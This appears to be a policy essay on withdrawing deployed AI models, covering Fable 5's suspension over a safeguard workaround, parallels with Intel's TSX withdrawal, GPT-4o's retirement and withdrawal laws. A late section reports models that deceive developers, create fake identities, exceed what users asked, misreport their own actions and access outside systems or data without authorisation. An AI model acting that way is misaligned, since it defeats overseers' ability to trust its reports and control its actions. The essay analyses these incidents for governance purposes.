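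Anthropic also had to stop access through other companies. Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its Copilot programming assistant on 12 June, apologised for the disruption, and said that Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models were unaffected. The software company Vercel, which also resold access, could not tell its customers when or whether the model would return. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* suggested using other Anthropic models.

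Some products kept offering Fable 5 after it was suspended. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from a company that makes tools for programmers, reports that users who selected the model in a chat assistant got an error each time. The error rate stayed high until GitLab removed Fable 5 from its services. GitLab had the same problem as libpthread in 2014, and removing the model served the same purpose as clearing the CPUID bits on Linux in 2021. Users then had to choose another model by hand.

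Anthropic's explanation did not reach everyone affected. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, one customer reported seeing only a message about "trouble finding the resource". A separate bug had already caused errors with Fable 5, so users first took the problem for a technical fault. The same customer, who reported spending thousands of dollars a month on Cursor, refused to finish a project with any other model and asked for a refund or credit. Another had just upgraded to a more expensive plan to use Fable 5 and wanted a refund.

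### The dispute over the flaw

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they did not surpass the standard Mythos had set.

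Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Politico that the government had turned to the controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", a remark that IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

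Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

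Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over flaws this limited, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said officials had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

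Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the workaround, as Amazon demonstrated it, gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that someone could find a more serious bypass and reach abilities that only Mythos-class models have. Anthropic did not rule this out, and at launch it had acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a much broader bypass in a brief test.

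But the government offered little public evidence that anyone had used Fable 5 to access those abilities. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

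### The return on 1 July

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. On 18 June, members of Congress asked for the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

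Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

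The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers. Anthropic described no change to Fable 5's weights, so its abilities presumably stayed the same. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with the official's account, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap that needs closing.

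The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the returned model worse because it blocked basic biology questions and restricted programming more. The programming complaint is consistent with the new classifier's behavior, but Anthropic had been sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 since launch.

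Subscribers were also unhappy because the suspension took away most of the period from 9 to 22 June, when Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in their subscriptions at no extra cost. After the model returned, Anthropic offered it to subscribers for up to half of their weekly usage until 7 July, then extended the period to 12 July after complaints. The usage limit was Anthropic's own commercial decision, not one of the government's conditions.

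Press reports give the length of the episode as anything from two to three weeks, although they largely agree on the dates:

- From 12 June to the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June was 14 days.
- From 12 June to the end of the controls on 30 June was 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, uses this figure, and S&P Global's "roughly 2.5 weeks" is close to it.
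- From 12 June to Fable 5's return on 1 July was 19 days, or 20 if both the first and last days count, as in Axios' "20-day showdown".

The interruption lasted about 19 days for most people who used Fable 5, and a little longer for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Sobhan and DeepLearning.AI rounded the 19 days up to three weeks, and Bove rounded them down to two.

### How the stages compare with TSX

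| Stage | What a request to Fable 5 produced | Closest TSX behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit at launch | A weaker answer, without notice | None |
| Suspension | An error | 2014: XBEGIN causes a fault |
| Flagged requests, before and after the suspension | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice | 2021: XBEGIN aborts and the program takes the lock |

The suspension resembles the 2014 TSX withdrawal because programs lost something they relied on while they were running. It was less destructive because an illegal-instruction fault normally ends the whole program, whereas a program can handle a 404 error, and this one included the name of a replacement. Restarting had helped on Ubuntu, but after the suspension someone had to change the program's settings or code to request another model.

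Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 is only partly like Intel's 2021 update. Programs that fell back on locks lost only speed, but Opus 4.8 may give a worse answer or fail at a task that Fable 5 could do. The classifiers also divert only some requests, so they are closer to Intel's partial measures of 2018.

On 12 June Anthropic could probably have used the gentler method for everyone by sending all Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which the directive did not cover. Programs would have kept running, as they did when Intel forced transactions to abort, but customers would have received answers from a model they had not chosen. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers and testing requirements before switching models. An automatic switch would have bypassed those checks, whereas the error stopped the work and left customers to choose a replacement.

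## What users depend on and what they fall back on

How much a withdrawal hurts users depends on what they used the feature for. Some depend on it for speed, and without it they get the same result more slowly. Some depend on it because nothing else they have does the job well enough. Others depend on its manner, such as the tone of a chatbot they have talked to for months, and may feel a loss even if the replacement is more accurate. Programs used TSX for speed, but people use AI models for all three reasons, often at once.

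### How much speed TSX gave

Press reports repeat two figures for TSX's performance gains, 40% for programs and four to five times for databases. The figures probably come from two papers with Intel co-authors, both of which measured something narrower than programs or databases in general.

The 40% matches the average speedup of 1.41 that Yoo and colleagues measured with eight threads on six programs, including a physics simulation and a program that lays out chips. Two of the six were initially slower with TSX because each transaction made only one small update and took more time to start than it saved. The researchers then rewrote most of the programs to make several updates per transaction, and the 1.41 includes the gains from those changes. In a separate test of seven programs that already divided their data among many small locks, TSX was only about as fast as those locks. Five of the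 seven ran about equally well even with a single lock, presumably because their threads seldom had to wait.

The database figure probably goes back to *Improving In-Memory Database Index Performance with Intel Transactional Synchronization Extensions* (Karnagel, Dementiev and colleagues, 2014). They compared TSX with a read-write lock, which admits only one writer at a time, on an index from SAP HANA, SAP's in-memory database. An index is the structure a database uses to find entries. TSX was 4.6 times as fast as the lock when eight threads only inserted entries, but slightly slower when they only read.

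The gain took a lot of tuning. At first, nearly 75% of insertions ended up taking the lock, partly because threads kept updating the same few counters. The researchers gave each processor core its own counters and changed the search to read less memory, which cut the share to 1.3%. They measured operations on an index, which are only part of the work in a database transaction, so "four to five times more transactions" overstates their result.

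For a whole database, Intel advertised an improvement of "up to 6 times" in 2015. The small print of the advertisement shows how much of this came from TSX:

| Four-processor server running SAP HANA | Transactions per minute | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Older processors, older version of HANA | 14,327 | |
| Older processors, newer version of HANA | 26,139 | 1.8 times |
| Newer processors, TSX off | 39,330 | 1.5 times |
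| Newer processors, TSX on | 89,619 | 2.3 times |

TSX alone therefore multiplied throughput by 2.3, and the rest of the gain came from newer software and processors. The figures come from SAP's internal tests of inserting and looking up data. A company with exactly that workload would lose 56% of its throughput without TSX, but few customers' workloads would match it.

### Why most people noticed nothing

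Large databases had the most to lose, and SAP still describes TSX as part of HANA. But these databases run on big servers, which Intel's 2021 update mostly did not affect. Linux's default setting was more likely than the update to switch TSX off on those servers, except in SUSE's version, which Intel had used for the tests in the table.

Losing TSX had little effect on most desktop software. That software also had to run on the many processors that never had TSX, so programmers who cared about speed had already found other ways to keep threads from waiting. One reader of Mott's article joked about refusing to tolerate the loss, then admitted that they had never heard of TSX and couldn't name a program that would run worse without it.

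### Virtual machines that could not move

Some companies that gained nothing from TSX still had trouble when it disappeared. They ran virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical computer called the host. Companies often move a virtual machine to another host so that they can update or repair the original host. In a live migration, the programs inside the virtual machine keep running during the move. Those programs may have checked for TSX when they started, as libpthread did in 2014, and they would keep using it after the move. The management software therefore blocks the move if the new host lacks a feature that the old one offered.

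Kohler (2022), in *x86/tsx*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, explained how the 2021 withdrawal could stop virtual machines from moving between hosts. Kohler worked at Nutanix, which sells software for running virtual machines. When a company installs the new microcode and a recent kernel on one of several hosts that all report TSX, Linux detects that every transaction on that host would abort and hides the TSX bits. This helps ordinary programs, but it also makes the updated host look incompatible with the others, so virtual machines that started with TSX may be unable to move to it.

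Red Hat's *Guidance on Intel TSX impact on OpenStack guests* warns that migration can fail when hosts have different TSX settings. Launchpad's *Automatic configuration of TSX flag on cmdline* describes one such failure during an upgrade, when the old host ran a version of Red Hat's system with TSX on and the new host ran a version that turned it off. The migration stopped with the message "missing features: hle,rtm". Red Hat also listed a known issue in which virtual machines that imitated a Cooper Lake Xeon processor could not start on a host with TSX off. Migration problems have continued for years, and Red Hat's *Host-model CPU features HLE and RTM not always reported as required*, an unresolved bug report, concerns failures in versions 4.20 to 4.22 of its software for virtual machines.

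Nutanix kept TSX on to avoid such failures, even though, in Kohler's words, "no one likely uses it". This slowed down every customer on one generation of servers, because the processor had to keep clearing its buffers to defend against TAA. Dave Hansen suggested that Nutanix accept a one-time disruption and turn TSX off everywhere. Kohler replied that thousands of customers managed their own hosts, and each would first have to shut down and restart all its virtual machines. Nutanix had begun to hide TSX from virtual machines as they restarted, but Kohler expected the change to take years.

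Kohler wanted a setting that would abort every transaction but leave the TSX bits visible. Gupta replied that an early version of the 2021 patches had included one, called "fake", but the developers had dropped it because they knew of no real use for it. The developers had thought about programs that ran transactions, but Nutanix's customers only needed TSX to appear in the list of features.

### When the fallback is a weaker model

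A TSX program that falls back on a lock only runs more slowly, but a user who falls back on a weaker AI model may get a different answer, and small differences add up over a long task.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an assistant has to complete a task of 20 steps, such as finding a fault in a program, editing several files and running the tests, and one failed step spoils the whole task. If the steps are independent and it succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it finishes the task 82% of the time (0.99^20). A weaker model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes only 36% of the time (0.95^20), even though the two models look similar on any single step.

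The gap shrinks if the assistant can detect its failures. If the weaker model detected every failed step and could retry each one once, it would finish 95% of its tasks. If a customer instead checked the finished work and restarted the task whenever it was wrong, the weaker model would need 2.8 attempts on average and the stronger one 1.2. In both cases, falling back to the weaker model would mainly make the work slower, as falling back to a lock does.

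Often, though, nobody notices when a model fails. TSX catches conflicts before they do harm, but a model can produce faulty code or a false figure that looks correct, and it may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone finds the error. Some steps may also be too hard for the weaker model however often it tries. A TSX transaction that is too large for the processor's cache also fails repeatedly, but the program can still complete the work by taking the lock.

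Falling back to a weaker model is most like falling back to a lock in tasks where someone can easily check the result and undo a mistake. A programmer with a good set of tests may lose only time by switching to a weaker model. Someone who relies on a model for advice they cannot check themselves may get worse advice without knowing it.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

Even a stronger model may not be an adequate fallback. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, for most ChatGPT users, removed GPT-4o from the model menu without advance notice. GPT-5 scored higher on OpenAI's tests, but many users protested. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, such as routines for writing fiction. Others had grown attached to its warmth and said they had lost a friend.

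Some complaints were about how well GPT-5 worked. The software that chose between its faster and slower versions had broken down on launch day, and Sam Altman acknowledged that this had made the model seem less capable. Fixing it did not satisfy the people who missed GPT-4o's personality.

On 8 August Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by 13 August it was back in the menu for all of them. Free users did not get it back. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. He also said that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

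OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o, announcing the decision on 29 January 2026 and removing the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but OpenAI kept to the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not choose it. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could also mean hundreds of thousands of people.

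By then, OpenAI had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models, so users could recover some of the old manner. Each user has to judge whether that is enough, because no benchmark can show that two models feel the same to talk to. By contrast, a database company that loses TSX can measure the loss and buy more servers.

OpenAI also had reason not to reproduce GPT-4o's manner exactly. The flattery that led to the April 2025 rollback was an exaggerated form of the warmth that many people liked. If a developer withdraws a model because of its manner, a fallback that satisfies the most attached users would bring the problem back.

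### Removing Claude from US agencies

US agencies stopped using Claude in early 2026 because the government had decided to, whereas ChatGPT's users had lost GPT-4o through OpenAI's decision. President Trump's order of 27 February allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", but the others had to stop at once. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records how quickly the agencies acted:

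| Agency | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use; the models were gone from its systems by the end of the week | 2 March |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March |
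| Department of War | Told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | 5 March |

The Pentagon's deadline would have fallen on 1 September. Agencies probably moved at different speeds because some depended on Claude more than others, and some were more eager to comply. An office that used Claude to draft letters could go back to writing them itself. The Pentagon had Claude on its secure networks and in its contractors' products, and Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition" to another supplier.

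The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had apparently decided to remove the model before it knew what relied on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, so their immediate fallback was to stop that work.

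Contractors also did not know which rules applied to products containing work done with Claude's help. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed on Anthropic's side, describes "workflows thrown into disarray" and companies that might have to redesign what they sold to the government. TSX never caused this problem, because a bank balance is the same whether a thread updated it in a transaction or under a lock. A company that has used Claude throughout its software may struggle to list the parts the model helped write.

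The associations had an interest in describing the harm as serious, but the District Court also found it undisputed that contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Anthropic. One company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so at least some customers could replace Anthropic's model. On 26 March, three weeks into the Pentagon's 180 days, the court temporarily blocked the orders but left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means.

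### Fixed versions, notice and tested alternatives

Customers can reduce the harm from a withdrawal by preparing for it. A business that stays on a fixed, date-stamped version of a model can test its product against that version and expect similar behaviour the next day. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had no such option, so its personality could change in April 2025 without their doing anything.

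A fixed version protects customers against gradual change but not against retirement, so they also need notice. In its published policy, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That may be plenty for a company that uses a model to summarise documents, but the Pentagon gave itself three times as long, and Nutanix needed years to phase out a processor feature that hardly anyone used. ChatGPT's users had no warning in August 2025, and Fable 5's customers had only hours' notice in June 2026.

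Advance notice is most useful to a customer who already has an alternative that works. TSX fallback code ran every day because transactions routinely aborted, but a company that uses AI has to test its fallback deliberately, for example by regularly giving a second model a small share of its real work. It should compare the two models on whole tasks, because short tests can hide the difference. In 20 trials of a single step, the weaker model in the example above would fail only once on average, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

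The second model should also be one that the same event is unlikely to remove. When Fable 5 went offline in June, users could fall back on another Claude model, but an agency that had to give up all of Anthropic's products in February could not. Keeping a second supplier costs money, and on a secure network the second model needs its own testing and approval. For many uses of AI, this would cost more than the likely loss.

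A serious objection to fixed versions and long notice periods is that they keep flawed models in use. A company that has adapted its product to one version has a reason to refuse a safer one, just as some Haswell owners considered refusing the microcode that removed TSX. The longer the company stays on the old version, the more it builds around that version's behavior. If the flaw is a dangerous ability, a 60-day notice period also leaves it available for misuse during that time.

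Developers can partly answer this objection by leaving the weights fixed and updating the safeguard classifiers around them. Customers keep the model they tested, and the developer can block newly discovered misuse. But the product as a whole can still change, as programmers found when Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier.

Developers can also base the notice period on the reason for the withdrawal, giving months for a routine retirement and little or none for a dangerous flaw. This is sensible, but in an emergency a tested alternative is the only one of these preparations that still helps customers.

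## Plans and legal powers for withdrawing an AI model

Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, while Intel disclosed the second TSX flaw almost three years before it switched the feature off. An AI developer may have to decide within hours whether the evidence justifies a withdrawal, and users fare better if the developer has planned for that decision. Researchers proposed such plans in 2023, but the company policies and laws written since deal mainly with whether to release a model.

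### The deployment-corrections proposal

The first detailed proposal came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted the methods cybersecurity teams use to respond to break-ins. They wanted developers to be able to restrict a deployed model quickly, for some users or for everyone.

They did not think testing before release could catch every danger. Testers cannot try every use, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more dangerous after release, even if its weights stay the same, because users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it.

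The proposal describes five kinds of correction:

| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking a group of users, or admitting only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of requests per hour |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filtering answers, or stopping customers from training the model further |
| Limits on uses | Forbidding high-stakes applications, or cutting off tools such as web browsing |
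| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, powering down its servers, or destroying it |

Developers can combine these measures. For example, they can withdraw a model from everyone except users on an approved list, such as an emergency service. A shutdown may have to include older versions, because they may share the fault.

The work has four stages:

1. To prepare, the developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for action and decides who may act. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services affect people's safety, and writes into its contracts that it may restrict the model.
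2. The developer then monitors the model through repeated tests, automated checks of requests and answers, and reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. When an incident is real, the developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage, moves critical customers to their fallbacks and starts to repair the cause. Containing the damage may take minutes, but a repair may require retraining and weeks of tests.
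4. To recover, the developer has outsiders test the repair before it restores service. It also compensates customers where appropriate and studies why its earlier checks failed.

One threshold O'Brien and colleagues suggest is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

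The researchers left open who should have the authority to order a shutdown, but gave reasons not to reserve it for senior managers. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning, and an automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers. By five, the security team suspects a hack but does not know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down, as the plan allows. They also pointed to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

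### Commercial pressure against acting

O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to hesitate to withdraw a model even with a good plan. A shutdown can break customers' products, damage the developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits if its contracts do not allow for one. Customers may move to a competitor and stay there. If the competitor's model has the same fault, the developer has lost business without making anyone much safer.

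The researchers contrasted this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either. The researchers feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once other businesses had built it into their products.

Some of the proposed remedies are ordinary business practice, such as offering a substitute model or service credits. A more unusual one comes from shipping, where shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs. AI companies could use a similar fund to cover part of the cost when one of them has to withdraw a model, though the fund would need rules against free riders.

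The proposal does not cover open-weight models, whose copies the developer cannot control, but an appendix describes a partial substitute. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, usually rented from a cloud company. That company could cut off a customer who was using an open-weight model to do harm, but it could not stop someone from running a copy on their own machines.

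### What companies have committed to

China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, have a similar sequence of four phases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The phases come from China's general emergency law, which also covers natural disasters and epidemics. The guidelines define four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of requests and answers.

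Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. They recommend frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to certain precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes, which in this analogy correspond to plans for withdrawing a model.

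OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 also emphasises prevention. A model whose remaining risks are too high "is not deployed" unless OpenAI can reduce them. OpenAI makes no equally clear promise about a model already in use. It records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. If something does undermine that judgement, OpenAI undertakes to reassess the risks and update its report on the model, at least for models under the EU's AI Act. Its incident plan also lets staff act to "mitigate and contain" harm. That could include withdrawing a model, but the framework does not specify when OpenAI would do so.

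Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards than the company had in place, and interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw it and substitute a less capable model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025 sets "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues report that crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

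The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than OpenAI's framework. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find its risks unacceptable. OpenAI offers its framework as the public summary of its safety policy under this code, so OpenAI has accepted withdrawal as a possible response even though the framework does not mention it. The developer still judges for itself whether the risks have become unacceptable.

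At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

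On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model did not always tell people what it had or had not done. Jain said training involves a trade-off, because a model also has to avoid "laziness" and keep working when it meets an obstacle.

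No customer was using the model, so no program depended on it, no cloud company had to remove it, and nobody needed a fallback. OpenAI could act on its own test results before the model had harmed any customer.

The decision still had drawbacks. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers. A company that cancels a release gives up future sales, but one that withdraws a deployed model also disrupts its customers' existing work.

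OpenAI faced a harder question with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

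The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the result concerning because the model was not certain of this and also attacked targets it had described as real. Customers were already using GPT-6 Astra, so removing it in response would have been a withdrawal, with the disruption that OpenAI avoided by cancelling GPT-6.1.

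Cancelling a release also leaves the developer in possession of the model. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. An unreleased model can still do harm. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that one had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI then tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

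Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but objected to a private company making it. A developer has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

### Powers to order a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model already on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The power has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after developers' obligations began. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make any safety commitments it offers binding. A developer that refuses the request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model risks a fine of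 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recall as getting it back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Switching off access to a hosted model achieves both. The developer of an open-weight model could stop supplying it, but could recall only the copies whose holders cooperated.

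A measure under Article 93 would apply only in the EU, and a developer can block a hosted model country by country. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal information. Lutnick's letter required excluding foreign nationals everywhere, which is much harder than blocking a country.

The United States has no comparable law for AI models. The Commerce Department can tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, which is how it brought about the suspension of Fable 5. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so the department can act quickly and its decisions are hard to contest.

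But export controls are poorly suited to withdrawing a dangerous model. They restrict access by foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality might comply and still offer the model to every American. Lawyers dispute whether the controls cover hosted models. The controls also generally exempt published software and technology, so they do little about weights that anyone can download.

Three major proposals before Congress would create broader powers, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which appeared that month in Transformer, the newsletter that published Jackson's article, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

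- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

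Requiring approval before release can also make a later withdrawal easier. California could bar Waymo from freeways in a day because companies need the state's permission to run driverless cars there.

State laws on advanced AI give officials information about incidents but no power to order a withdrawal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a framework and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A developer could meet every reporting deadline and leave the model running, unless its own framework required it to act.

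The EU's code sets deadlines for reports, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission can follow up a report with a request under Article 93.

### How much evidence a withdrawal needs

A developer or government that waits for proof may act too late. If a model has already given someone a pathogen design, closing that person's account will not get it back. But acting on weak evidence may needlessly take a useful model away from millions of people.

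The decision depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would then cause, *f* the share of that harm that a withdrawal would prevent, and *C* the cost of the withdrawal to users. On these terms alone, a withdrawal is worthwhile if:

```
p × f × H > C
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would be 50 times the cost of withdrawal. If withdrawal would prevent all of the harm, it is justified when the probability of harm is above 2%. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the harm with other models, the fraction that withdrawal prevents, *f*, is 0.1, and the probability has to exceed 20%.

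Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about these quantities. Anthropic's tests of other models suggested a low *f*, while the officials' view of the flaw implied a much higher *f* and *H*.

A mistaken withdrawal may also make companies and researchers less willing to disclose flaws. The government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 less than a day after Amazon reported the workaround. A developer that expects to lose its main product within hours has a reason to look less hard for flaws or to keep quiet about them. An outside researcher may hesitate to report a minor flaw if the report could shut down a service that many people use. If flaws often go unfound or unreported, the authorities will have less evidence when a serious danger appears.

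This argument is plausible, but companies can be slow to disclose problems for other reasons. Jackson reports that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. Compulsory deadlines make it riskier for companies to stay silent, and lawmakers can also reduce the risks of reporting. Under the EU's code, for instance, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

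O'Brien and colleagues also worried about false alarms. If a monitoring system raises too many, staff start to ignore it, and a system that acts automatically will withdraw models unnecessarily. They recommended a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Intel did something similar in 2018, when it restricted parts of TSX after seeing the flaw only in synthetic tests.

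Medical trials show how to act early without treating the first decision as final. During the Covid pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. An independent board investigates such cases and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. The process can be slow, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

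Withdrawing an AI model interrupts work that people are already doing, whereas pausing a trial mainly delays a product that the public does not yet have. The case for acting on thin evidence is therefore strongest when most users keep a working service, for example when only risky requests are sent to an older model. A full shutdown on thin evidence is justified only if the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and even then an independent reviewer should assess it by a set date. Lutnick's letter of 12 June instead applied "until further notice".
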